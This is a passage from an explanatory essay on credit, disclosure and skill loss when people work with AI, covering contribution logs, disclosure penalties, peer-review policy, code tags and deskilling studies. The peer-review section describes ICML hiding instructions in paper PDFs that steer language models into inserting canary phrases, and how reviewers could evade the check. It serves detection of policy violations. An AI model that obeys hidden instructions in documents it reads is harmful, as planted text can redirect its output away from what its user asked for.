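Kim and colleagues applied CoTrace to 638 real conversations about programming, data analysis, writing and planning. People did 75–89% of the shaping, and models did 96–99% of the executing. These percentages obscure a good deal of what the models decided. Models rarely set the overall goal, but in data analysis they introduced nearly half of the specific requirements. In simulated conversations, their share of the requirements rose from 31% to 70% when the simulated user gave vaguer instructions. A lawyer who asks for "something on termination" may therefore leave many small decisions to the model without noticing.

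Seeing the record can change how much of the work people think they did. Ten people planned a trip with a language model and rated everyone's contributions, then looked at CoTrace's analysis and rated them again. Their ratings of their own share of the execution fell by 1.8 points on a five-point scale, and nine of them said CoTrace had helped them notice things they had missed. This suggests that people misjudge their own part even soon after finishing, although Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the second ratings may partly reflect deference to the numbers on the screen.

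The scores also depend on choices that nobody can derive from a log. Suppose the model suggests that the client might renegotiate, and the lawyer then tells it to work out what renegotiating would cost. If her instruction counts as 1 and the model's suggestion as ½, she did two thirds of the shaping. If the suggestion counts as only ¼, she did four fifths. Manual checks found CoTrace more than 90% accurate at its separate steps, such as picking out requirements and labelling influence. This is good evidence that CoTrace finds the suggestion, but not that ½ is the right weight. Kim and colleagues call the scores estimates and say that people should make the final judgement.

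People may also agree on what happened but disagree about what should follow. Kim and colleagues asked two graduate students to act as teaching assistants and grade work by students who had used a language model. Using CoTrace, both graders described broadly similar patterns of use, but one gave a student 0 and the other kept the student's original mark of 100. They presumably disagreed about what students may delegate, and a more detailed log would not have settled that.

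### Facts that were never settled

Some researchers think logs have a deeper problem, because there may be no clear line between contributions for them to record. *Nobody Did This* (Imteyaz, Rifat and colleagues, 2026) describes "contribution dissolution", the blurring of who contributed what when AI agents reshape ideas as people are forming them. The paper argues that this begins with one person and then spreads to her team. She thinks with an agent instead of handing it a finished idea, so the boundary between her part and its part is never drawn. When she asks an agent to tidy up the team's meeting notes, it may reorganise the argument so that one colleague's main idea looks like a detail of another's.

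They contrast provenance with what they call "witnessed contribution". If a lawyer proposes in a meeting that the client should renegotiate, her colleagues hear her and can ask why, object, and see whether she keeps defending the idea. A log can record that a sentence about renegotiation appeared at 3:14 p.m., but it can't show whether the lawyer would have defended it against a sceptical colleague.

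Imteyaz and colleagues call reliance on disclosure statements, watermarks and logs the "documentation trap", because people who rely on them assume that the evidence exists and only has to be revealed. For a workshop in October 2026, they designed an exercise in which groups receive a report, its drafts and a complete log of everyone's interactions with an agent. The groups have to say who first thought of the central framing, whose view won when two people disagreed, which contributions survived the agent's rewriting, and who should answer for the report if its main claim is wrong. Imteyaz and colleagues predict that the groups won't be able to settle any of these questions from the log. The exercise is meant to start a discussion, and it would prove little about logs because the organisers write the log themselves.

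Their argument is strongest for ideas that, like the songwriters' chorus, developed jointly and may belong to nobody in particular. But in many cases there is a fact about whose idea it was, and somebody has forgotten it or nobody wrote it down. Imteyaz and colleagues cite the memory experiment in support of their view, but it partly supports the opposite one. Zindulka and colleagues could mark the participants' answers right or wrong only because their software had recorded where every idea came from, and such a log would have helped the participants a great deal.

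Accountability is a different question, because a firm can decide by rule who is accountable before anyone starts writing. The log of an entirely human project would not show who is accountable either, so the exercise should not treat this gap in the log as a sign of contribution dissolution.

A log can help a firm correct honest mistakes about who introduced a figure, a clause or an argument. It works less well for the ideas that took longest to develop, which may be the ones people most want credit for. It also covers only the tools that people let it cover, and workers who expect a log to be used against them have reason to use other tools.

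### Why workers keep quiet

Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, ran four experiments with 4,439 people and found that workers expect others to think less of them for using AI, and that others do. Dolan (2025) describes the experiments in *People who use AI may pay a social price*. In the first, people who imagined using generative AI at work expected managers and colleagues to see them as lazier and less competent than if they had used an ordinary software tool, and they were less willing to tell anyone about it. In the second, 1,215 people read descriptions of employees who got help from AI, from another source such as a colleague, or not at all. Participants rated the AI users as lazier, less competent, less diligent and less independent than both other groups.

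Judging workers more harshly for using AI than for getting a colleague's help is hard to defend as a simple matter of credit. If help is evidence that a worker could not manage alone, that should also apply to help from a colleague. Participants in He and colleagues' survey were more lenient toward AI users, but they were judging their own work.

*Research: The hidden penalty of using AI at work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025), a study of programmers, isolates the penalty better because reviewers assessed identical code. Only the description of how an engineer had made it varied. Reviewers who believed the engineer had used AI rated the engineer's competence 9% lower, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers. Giving an engineer somewhat less credit may be reasonable when a tool helped, but the reduction should not depend on the engineer's sex.

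Disclosing AI use also reduces trust. In the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann describe 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people, including students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors. The university's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* reports that, in these experiments, students trusted a professor 16% less on learning that AI had helped with grading, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Familiarity with AI didn't prevent this effect. However, trust fell most when someone used AI without saying so and others found out later.

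How far that last finding favours honesty depends on the worker's chance of being caught. Suppose, using invented figures, that the junior lawyer would lose 16 points of the partner's trust by admitting AI use and 40 if she were exposed. If she thinks there is a 20% chance of exposure, hiding it loses her 8 points on average (20% × 40), half as many as telling him. Telling him loses her less trust only when the chance of exposure is above 40%. Because the loss from disclosure is certain and the larger loss from exposure is not, a worker who expects to get away with it will often gain by keeping quiet.

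Interviews suggest that people do reason this way. In *Can GenAI Move from Individual Use to Collaborative Work?*, Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that journalists in Chinese newsrooms widely used AI to draft, summarise, translate and edit, but mostly in private. Many avoided discussing it because colleagues might take it as a sign of laziness or weak editorial standards. Hengzhi Ye, in *When No One Owns the Judgment*, calls this a "dark forest of effort", in which workers hide their own methods and see only one another's finished work.

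In Xia, Constantinides and colleagues' *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026), workers saw the ability to remove signs of AI from a text as confirming a person's expertise. Hiding AI use also reduced their chances to learn from each other, and it probably preserves the stigma against using AI. If careful users hide their use well and careless ones get caught, the AI users a manager knows about will be more careless than AI users in general, and she will go on believing that people who use AI are careless.

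The penalty varies. Reif and colleagues found that it disappeared for a digital task that clearly suited AI, such as sending personalised emails, and that frequent users of AI were less likely to see other users as lazy. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), on news writing, also found that some disclosures did not create this dilemma. However, the penalty may not vanish as people get used to the tools. Schilke and Reimann found only a slight reduction among people who liked technology. *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, a study of 1,030 people, found that younger participants reacted more strongly than older ones against doctors who said they used AI.

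An employer who wants honest disclosure therefore has to make it safe. If a firm asks lawyers to report their AI use and then cuts the bonuses of those who report the most, its lawyers will soon start underreporting.

### Hidden phrases in peer review

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the main conferences in AI research, tried a stricter approach in 2026. Researchers review one another's papers for the conference, and many had begun to use language models to do it. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of past reviewers in which about 40% strongly preferred a complete ban and about 30% strongly preferred a rule that allowed some use. Only 74 people answered, so the percentages are rough.

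ICML adopted both rules. Policy A banned reviewers from using language models, except inadvertently through things like web search. Policy B let reviewers use a model to understand a paper, find related work and polish what they had written. They could not ask it to summarise the paper, list its strengths and weaknesses, outline the review or suggest questions for the authors. Authors could insist on Policy A for their papers. Under either policy, reviewers were responsible for everything in their reviews.

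Policy B sensibly lets reviewers use a model for help with reading and wording but requires them to make the assessment themselves. Nobody can tell from a finished review whether the reviewer followed this rule, because a polished criticism reads the same whether the reviewer or the model thought of it. Agarwal and colleagues admitted in advance that they could not realistically enforce parts of the policy, such as the requirement to use models that protect the paper's privacy.

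The organisers could enforce Policy A, at least against careless people, using a method described in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026). They made a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and picked two at random for each paper. They then added an instruction to the paper's PDF, invisible to human readers, telling any language model to include both phrases in its review. Most of the models they tested followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. A reviewer working alone would almost never use both phrases by chance, since any particular pair had less than a one in ten billion chance of being selected. The organisers put the probability of wrongly flagging even one review under Policy A at 0.0001, and a person checked every flagged review.

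ICML found that 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use language models had broken that rule in 795 reviews, about 1% of the total. It deleted those reviews and removed the 51 reviewers who had broken the rule in more than half of theirs. Each submission had to name one of its authors as a reviewer, and 398 of the people caught were serving in that role. The conference rejected the 497 papers they were serving for, about 2% of all submissions. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* had warned that papers could be rejected in this way regardless of merit. The penalty was harsh for coauthors who had not broken the rule, though it gave them a strong reason to choose their reviewer carefully.

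The true number of violations was probably higher. The hidden instructions were public knowledge for almost the whole review period, and reviewers could defeat them by deleting them or editing the model's output. Agarwal and colleagues say the method may have caught only the most careless cases, in which someone gave the PDF to a model and copied out the answer. As in the newsrooms, people who hid their use well were less likely to be caught.

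The method also can't distinguish between people who delegated their judgement and people who didn't. A reviewer might have read a paper closely, formed her own objections, and then given a model the PDF and her notes to improve the prose. If the hidden phrases survived, she would have been caught breaking Policy A just like someone who never opened the paper. The organisers say they were not judging the quality of the reviews or anyone's intentions. They punished people for breaking a promise, which seems fair, since nobody who strongly preferred Policy B had to review under Policy A. But we can't tell from the 795 cases how many of those reviewers could have defended what they submitted.

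The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another large AI conference, instead told its authors and reviewers to disclose any use of a language model. It said it would reject papers that involved extensive undisclosed use. The threat of rejection gives people a reason to disclose, but the organisers still have to find out who hasn't.

### Tags in software

Programmers already attach names to their work more carefully than most professionals. Git, which most of them use to track changes, records an author for every change, and a team can look up who last edited any line. People can also add short tags to the description of a change. "Co-authored-by" names a second contributor, and some coding tools now insert this tag with their own name. In the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, a person who adds "Signed-off-by" certifies that they have the legal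 right to submit the code. The kernel's guidelines ask contributors to name any AI tool they used in a separate "Assisted-by" tag and forbid the tool from adding "Signed-off-by".

Separate tags for tool assistance and human responsibility are useful because anyone who finds a fault knows which person to ask, and the project can later check whether changes made with a certain tool cause more trouble. The assistance tag is much less useful for assigning credit, because it looks the same whether the tool completed three lines or designed the whole feature. The contributor also usually decides whether to include it, and the experiment with identical code shows why an engineer might leave it out.

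Programmers may also disagree about what a tag should measure. Li, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Vibe Coding in Product Teams*, interviewed 22 designers, engineers, managers and others who describe what they want in ordinary language and let AI write the code. They tied ownership to deciding what the product should do, not to writing the code. On that view, the person who conceived a product can still claim it as her own when a tag says that AI wrote the code. But the conversations that Kim and colleagues analysed suggest that AI also makes some of the decisions about what a product should do. In technical work, models supplied some kinds of requirement, such as checks for correctness, that users rarely specified. Someone who says she decided what the product should do may therefore be claiming a few decisions that she didn't make.

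### Asking people to defend the judgement

In *When No One Owns the Judgment*, Ye starts from the work as it stands rather than its history, and proposes that somebody must be able to defend certain judgements in it. For a peer review, these might be whether the paper is new, what its weaknesses are and whether to accept it. For a news story, they might be how to frame the facts, how to interpret a source and whether publication is too risky. Ye doesn't think defending them requires a record of every prompt. A reviewer could even take a criticism from a model if she had assessed it herself and could defend it from her own understanding of the paper.

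Testing whether the lawyer can defend her advice avoids much of the trouble with memory and concealment. She doesn't have to remember who first mentioned renegotiation, only explain why it is the right advice. She also has less to gain by hiding the model's part, since an argument that came from a model passes if she can defend it. The test works even when the contributions are so mixed that there is no fact about whose idea it was, because it depends only on whether she can answer objections to the idea now.

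The partner can't use the proposal to work out how much credit she deserves, though, and Ye doesn't offer it for that purpose. It could also become a formality. If "I understand this judgement and endorse it" becomes a box on a form, people will tick it as readily as they sign memos, so someone has to ask real questions, which takes time. ICML's 795 violations were about 1% of its reviews, which implies roughly 80,000 reviews. Questioning the writers of one review in fifty would mean about 1,600 conversations, each with an examiner who had read the paper. This is easier for a law firm, because a partner already reads the memo and could spare ten minutes for questions about its two or three riskiest conclusions.

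How much he learns depends on what he asks. If he asks her to summarise the advice, anyone who has read the memo can pass. He learns more if he changes a fact, for example by asking what she would advise if the supplier offered a discount to keep the contract. He could also ask which conclusion she trusts least, or what the other side's lawyer will attack. If the memo doesn't contain the answers, she has to reason from the contract.

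Even a good set of questions distinguishes some ways of working better than others. Suppose a partner questions a lawyer about her argument, and that 90% of lawyers who did the reasoning themselves would pass, along with 60% of those who carefully studied a model's draft and 10% of those who hardly read it. A pass multiplies the odds that she did the reasoning rather than hardly read the draft by nine (90 ÷ 10), but it multiplies the odds that she did the reasoning rather than studied the draft by only 1.5 (90 ÷ 60). The partner can be fairly confident that she didn't hand in the model's work unread, but he has learned little about whether the argument was originally hers.

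That may be enough for answerability, but not for judging skill. Answering a question about clause 14 is easier than reading a forty-page contract and noticing that clause 14 matters. A lawyer who has lost the ability to find such clauses might defend every memo well for years, as long as the model kept finding them for her.

A failed defence can also mislead. Some people argue badly aloud, especially in a second language or in front of the person who sets their pay, and a written reply to an unexpected objection may be fairer to them. Delay can weaken a defence too. After a week, participants in the memory experiment recognised 97.6% of the solutions they had produced entirely by themselves, but only 87.9% of those that AI had helped with at both stages. If a regulator questions the lawyer a year after she signed, she may have forgotten reasoning that she understood at the time. The partner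 should question her before the memo goes out, while he can still stop it if her answers are poor.

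## Do people lose skill when a tool does the work?

A partner who questions the junior lawyer about her memo can find out whether she understands it, but not whether she drafts better or worse than she did before the firm bought the model. For that, he would have to test her without the model, once before she started using it and again later. He would also have to test lawyers who never used it, because people get better or worse at their jobs for many other reasons.

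### What a test has to measure

Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, writes K₀ for what a person can do without the tool at the start and K₁ for what she can do without it after a period of use. The change in her unassisted ability is ΔK = K₁ − K₀. To isolate the tool's effect, a researcher subtracts the change in a comparison group over the same period:

Effect of the tool = ΔK (users) − ΔK (non-users)

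Suppose a firm picks half of its junior lawyers at random and gives them a model. An examiner marks everyone's memos out of 100 at the start and a year later.

| | Unassisted, at the start | Unassisted, a year later | Change | With the model, a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers who used the model | 60 | 56 | −4 | 85 |
| Lawyers who didn't | 60 | 70 | +10 | Not tested |

The users scored 14 points lower than they would have without the model. Four of those points are deskilling, because the lawyers lost skill they already had. The other ten are never-skilling, because the lawyers would have gained them from a year of ordinary drafting. If the firm tested only the users, it would notice the four-point drop but miss the ten points they never gained. If it read only their finished memos, which scored 85, it would miss the whole loss. If the users had instead improved from 60 to 65,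 they would have seemed to be learning, but they would still have scored five points lower than without the model.

Much of the evidence about AI at work consists of scores like those 85s. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports that in a randomised experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, customer service agents with an AI assistant identified problems faster and got higher ratings from customers. Ratings rose most for the agents whose earlier ratings were lowest. These results measure work done with the assistant, and the paper leaves learning and deskilling to later research.

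AI companies' records have the same limitation. Fan points out that Anthropic has used more than four million conversations to build an index of how people use its model. Researchers can see in the index what people asked for and got, but not what those people could have done alone.

Assisted and unassisted scores can move in opposite directions. Fan describes a study of 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform where students took both supervised and unsupervised tests. After ChatGPT came out, the students spent less time on the kinds of problem it could solve, and their scores rose on unsupervised tests but fell on supervised ones.

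### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some newer equipment uses AI to analyse the video live and draw a box around anything suspicious. Many hospitals track the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Researchers can use this rate to measure doctors' unassisted skill by counting only colonoscopies done with the AI switched off.

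Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021, after which their doctors used it for some colonoscopies and not for others. The study compared 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI, some from the three months before it was introduced and the rest from the three months after. Each of the 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had an average of 28 years' experience. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews the study in detail.

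Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%), about 39 fewer patients than they would have at their earlier rate. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the true fall could be much smaller or larger than six points.

The study's main weakness is that it had no comparison group of doctors who never got the AI, so anything else that changed at the four centres that winter could have caused the fall. The share of patients who were women fell from 62% before the AI arrived to 55% afterwards, but that can't explain the result. Men are more likely to have adenomas, so a larger share of men should have raised the detection rate. Going by the raw figures, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by about 27%. After Budzyń and colleagues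 adjusted for differences such as age and sex, the fall was 31%.

Workload is a more serious alternative explanation. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI arrived. Tired or hurried doctors may find less. Zhou notes that the study doesn't report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would have shown whether they were rushing. The doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, about as often as before, but these were too rare for a small change to show.

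If the fall is real, it makes the evidence that the AI works harder to interpret. An analysis of 44 trials found adenoma detection rates of 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without it. Budzyń and colleagues ask whether part of that gap could come from doctors who had become worse at working without AI. Zhou thinks this is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial had used AI before.

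Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists across 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped. Mori was also one of Budzyń's coauthors. They grouped the doctors by whether they had previously done more or fewer than 1,000 colonoscopies. They counted polyps (growths of any kind) at least 5 millimetres wide, because a doctor can record these without waiting for laboratory results. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one such polyp.

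| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with the AI. After they stopped using it, their adjusted odds of finding one were only 3% higher than before the AI, a difference that could easily be chance. Without adjustment, they kept over half of the gain, but their patients in this last period were older and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease, both of which make a polyp more likely. Pedersen and colleagues concluded that these doctors had neither gained nor lost skill.

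That conclusion depends on what the doctors would have learned without AI. On average, their last examinations came about 17 months after their first, and beginners usually improve with practice. If similar doctors without AI would have improved in that time, some never-skilling occurred despite the flat result. But Pedersen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which trainees' detection rates stopped rising after about 300 colonoscopies, so there may have been little left to learn. Only a comparison group could settle this. Three of the seven doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last period, too few to say much about any of those three.

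The experienced doctors are a closer match for the Polish ones, and their unassisted results hardly changed. But they got no benefit from the AI while they had it, possibly because they didn't pay much attention to it. A doctor who ignores the boxes on the screen is still practising, so she has no reason to get worse. Their results are also compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, which is nearly as large as the fall among the Polish doctors.

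Pedersen and colleagues suggest another explanation for the difference. The Polish doctors were still using AI on some days and working without it on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Perhaps unassisted performance falls while doctors use AI regularly and recovers after they stop. That would fit both sets of results, but nobody has yet measured the same doctors in both periods.

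A third study suggests that AI can help beginners learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three Polish endoscopists who had trained with AI with three who had trained without it. In each doctor's first 1,000 unassisted colonoscopies after training, those who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, against 30.3% for the others. They also found flat growths called sessile lesions in 12.5% of patients, against 7.1%.

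The comparison covers 6,000 patients but only six doctors, three in each group, so the result is less certain than it looks. The doctors were not randomly assigned to their training, and one unusually talented trainee or good teacher could account for much of the difference. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that training with AI always produces worse doctors.

Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviewed the medical evidence and concluded that the signs of harm come from single studies or weak study designs and don't establish how large or lasting the harm is. That seems fair. The Polish result is a good reason to test doctors regularly without AI, but it is weak evidence of how much skill any one of them will lose.

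### New code and school mathematics

Experiments outside medicine have stronger designs because researchers can randomly assign who gets the AI. But most of them test learners, so they are better evidence that people fail to develop a skill (never-skilling) than that they lose one they already had (deskilling).

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers who used Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a code library for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two small tasks with Trio. Half could use an AI assistant, which would write all of the code if asked. Then everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI.

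Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports that the AI users averaged 50% on the quiz and those without AI averaged 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. All of the AI users finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second. A manager who saw only completed tasks would therefore have preferred the group that had learned less. The AI users weren't significantly faster on average, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

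None of these programmers lost a skill, since none of them knew Trio beforehand. Shen and Tamkin used GPT-4o, an older model that people consulted through a chat window. They expect people to learn even less with tools that write code without waiting for questions.

They also had trouble keeping people from using AI. In their first trial runs, on a different recruitment platform, a quarter to a third of the people who were supposed to work without it used it anyway. For the main study, they changed platforms and watched screen recordings to make sure this didn't happen. An employer who wants a comparison group may find this harder still, because she would have to stop some of her staff from using a tool they already rely on.

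*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a much larger experiment with nearly a thousand high school students. It took place in about fifty classrooms at a Turkish school in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. The students practised mathematics in four 90-minute sessions. One group used textbooks and notes, another used a chatbot much like ChatGPT, and a third used a version designed to protect learning by giving hints instead of solutions.

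| | Grades in practice, with the tool | Grades later, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Guided tutor | 127% higher | No detectable difference |

Both rows compare the students with those who used textbooks and notes. The students' 17% is a percentage of the comparison group's grade, while the programmers' gap was 17 percentage points, about a quarter of their own comparison group's average score.

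Students with the ordinary chatbot did much better in practice but worse when they worked alone, so a teacher who saw only their practice grades would have misjudged how much they were learning. Students with the guided tutor avoided that loss, but their practice grades were misleading too. Their grades more than doubled in practice, yet when they worked alone they did only about as well as they would have after practicing with the textbook.

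### Less able, or trying less?

A doctor who finds fewer adenomas may have become worse at recognising them, or she may be looking less carefully. The harm to her patients is the same, but the remedies differ. A warning or a shorter shift might restore her attention, whereas she would need practice to recover a lost skill.

Budzyń and colleagues seem to favour attention as the explanation. In *Is AI ruining our skills?*, Lenharo (2026) quotes their suggestion that constant exposure to AI can make clinicians "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they decide without it. Osmani doubts that someone with nearly three decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that the doctors may have changed their habits instead. Zhou mentions an experiment in which people's eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when AI was marking the polyps. If doctors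 kept that habit with the AI off, they could miss an adenoma near the edge of the picture that they would recognise at once if someone pointed to it.

Attention may also explain the encouraging results for trainees. Orzeszko and colleagues found that doctors who had trained with AI spent about 0.8 minutes longer inspecting the bowel, although more than a third of the inspection times were missing from the records. These doctors may have learned to recognize adenomas better or just to look for longer.

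The colonoscopy studies measured only results with patients, so they don't show whether doctors lost skill or paid less attention. A researcher could separate the two by showing doctors short video clips, some with adenomas and some without, and paying them for correct answers. If they did as well as before on the clips but worse with patients, they would have kept the skill but applied it less.

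*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, some with an assistant that had been given the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and neither skips nor wrong answers affected their pay. The second experiment added a short test at the start, and the third used reading comprehension instead of fractions.

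Liu and colleagues report how many of the final problems people solved and how many they skipped, so the rest must be wrong answers. The table divides the gap between the groups into skipped problems and wrong answers, in percentage points.

| | Solved after using AI | Solved without ever using AI | Gap | From more skipping | From more wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 17 | 9 | 8 |
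| Fractions, with a test first | 71% | 77% | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 13 | 7 | 6 |

About half of each gap comes from people who didn't attempt an answer. Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a measure of persistence that is independent of ability. That is too strong, because people have more reason to skip a problem they can't do, and those who have stopped trying can type a wrong answer instead of skipping. In the second experiment, the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance. Still, with so much of each gap coming from skipping, lost ability is unlikely to explain all of it.

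The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably inflated. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but people with AI could meet this requirement by copying answers. As a result, the exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only six of the 191 with it, which left more of the weak participants in the AI group. The second experiment fixed this by basing exclusions on the test at the start, and the gap shrank to 6 points.

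Adults are unlikely to forget how to add fractions in about fifteen minutes. The people without AI had just practised on a dozen problems, so some of the gap between the groups may come from practice that the AI users missed. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change how long people expect a problem to take, which makes working alone feel like more trouble. The AI users may also have been annoyed at losing their help.

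In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) gave similar fraction problems to 704 people in Britain, but told them in advance that the final test would be without AI. People who had practised with an ordinary AI assistant solved 62% of the final problems, compared with 65% for people who had practised without one, a difference that could easily be chance. The two groups also reported similar mental effort during the test (7.8 and 7.6, respectively, on a nine-point scale). Perhaps people practise more seriously, or cope better with losing the tool, when they know in advance that they will lose it.

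However, the assistants also differed. Maier and colleagues' version gave only guidance unless someone explicitly asked for the answer, and fewer than 40% of users ever did. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, 61% of AI users said they had used the AI mainly to get answers. Maier and colleagues' result is also too imprecise to rule out a loss as large as the one in that experiment.

### Asking for answers and asking for explanations

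People with the same assistant can learn very different amounts from it. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the programmers who had AI and sorted them into six groups by how they used it. Programmers without AI averaged 67% on the quiz.

| What they asked the AI to do | People | Minutes on the tasks | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Answer a question or two, then write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
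| Find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Explain concepts only | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Write code and explain it | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Write code, then answer questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The people who asked only about concepts did about as well on the quiz as those without AI, and they took only two and a half minutes longer than those who had the AI write everything. The people who kept asking the AI to fix their errors scored worst and were also the slowest. An observer could easily mistake them for conscientious users because they asked so many questions.

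These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own methods. A curious programmer who asked for explanations and did well on the quiz might have done just as well without AI. Liu and colleagues' second experiment shows how comparing self-selected groups can mislead. Among people with the assistant, those who mainly wanted answers later solved 65% of the problems, those who wanted hints solved 76%, and those who said they hadn't used it solved 89%. The comparison group, who also worked without AI, solved 77%. The non-users had much the same practice as the comparison group, so most of their 12-point lead probably reflects differences between the people in the two groups. A test at the start had found no significant difference between the groups, but it had only three easy problems.

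To find out whether changing how people use AI improves their learning, researchers need a randomized experiment. Maier and colleagues ran one using what they call metacognitive feedback, which helps people notice how they are thinking and learning. After each practice problem, some participants saw a short message about how they had used the assistant, what that meant for their practice, and what to watch for next time. The message didn't tell them to ask for less help.

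The messages roughly halved the odds that someone would ask for a complete answer. About as many people asked for at least one with the messages as without them, but those who did were less likely to ask for another on the next problem (56% of the time, against 70%). On the final test, people who got the messages solved about 65% of the problems, compared with about 60% for people who had AI without them. The evidence for that improvement is fairly weak, since the 95% confidence interval just includes no effect. Even with the messages, people did only as well as those who had practised without AI.

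Maier and colleagues also tried giving ten points for a correct answer reached without much help, but only one if the assistant had supplied the whole answer. This made people less likely to use the assistant on a given problem, but it didn't significantly reduce their requests for complete answers, and they did no better on the test. A law firm that only discouraged its junior lawyers from using the model could get a similar result. Showing them which parts of the memo they had left to the model would probably work better.

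### What remains when the tool is gone

In some settings, people have kept part of what they gained from a tool. The clearest workplace evidence comes from the 5,179 customer support agents described earlier, whose assistant sometimes stopped working. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that during these outages, agents who had used the assistant were still more productive than they had been before they got it. The gains were larger for agents who had used it for longer and followed its suggestions more closely.

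An outage is a useful test because nobody at the firm chose which customers would call during it, and the agents had no time to prepare. But the outages were short, and the agents presumably expected the assistant to come back, so they don't show how the agents would have done after a year without it. Support work may also be unusually good for learning from AI, because many times a day an agent reads a suggestion, decides whether to send it and soon sees how the customer reacts.

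Fan describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people took supervised tests without AI. Those who had earlier had access to an AI assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, enough to put an average person ahead of about 61% of the comparison group. Most of this gain remained a week later. It was concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain things, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it. Like the programmers in the six groups, these people had chosen how to use the assistant, so the comparison between them has the same weakness.

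The largest improvement Fan reports came when the AI did none of the task. Kumar and colleagues had 968 people practise responding with empathy while an AI assessed their attempts and advised them. Participants improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures, enough to move an average person ahead of about five in six of the others. The junior lawyer could do the equivalent by writing the memo herself and then asking the model what was wrong with it.

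Other workers didn't keep the gains they made with AI. Shen and Tamkin cite a study by Wiles and colleagues in which consultants without technical training could do data science with AI, but not after they lost access to it. Wiles and colleagues compared the AI to an "exoskeleton". Wu and colleagues found much the same for writing tasks such as performance reviews and welcome emails. People wrote better with AI, but the improvement didn't carry over to the next task when they worked alone. The workers in both studies may have been no worse than when they started, so this is a failure to learn rather than deskilling.

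Most of these experiments were too short to show much about how long any effect lasts. Liu and colleagues, Shen and Tamkin, and Maier and colleagues all tested people in the same session they used the AI. Contractor and Reyes waited a week. In another experiment that Fan describes, Barcaui gave 120 people a surprise test after 45 days. Those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied in the traditional way. In Norway, the average time between the examinations with AI and the last examinations was about four months for experienced doctors and about six months for inexperienced ones.

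The accountants who couldn't manage without their software had relied on it for more than a decade, according to Lenharo, much longer than anyone in these experiments had relied on a tool. Low effort is a poor explanation for what they had forgotten, since they still had the accounts to do. But nobody had tested them before the software arrived, so we can't say how much each of them once knew. The software also wasn't AI in the modern sense, and staff turnover can look like forgetting if the people who knew the process have left.

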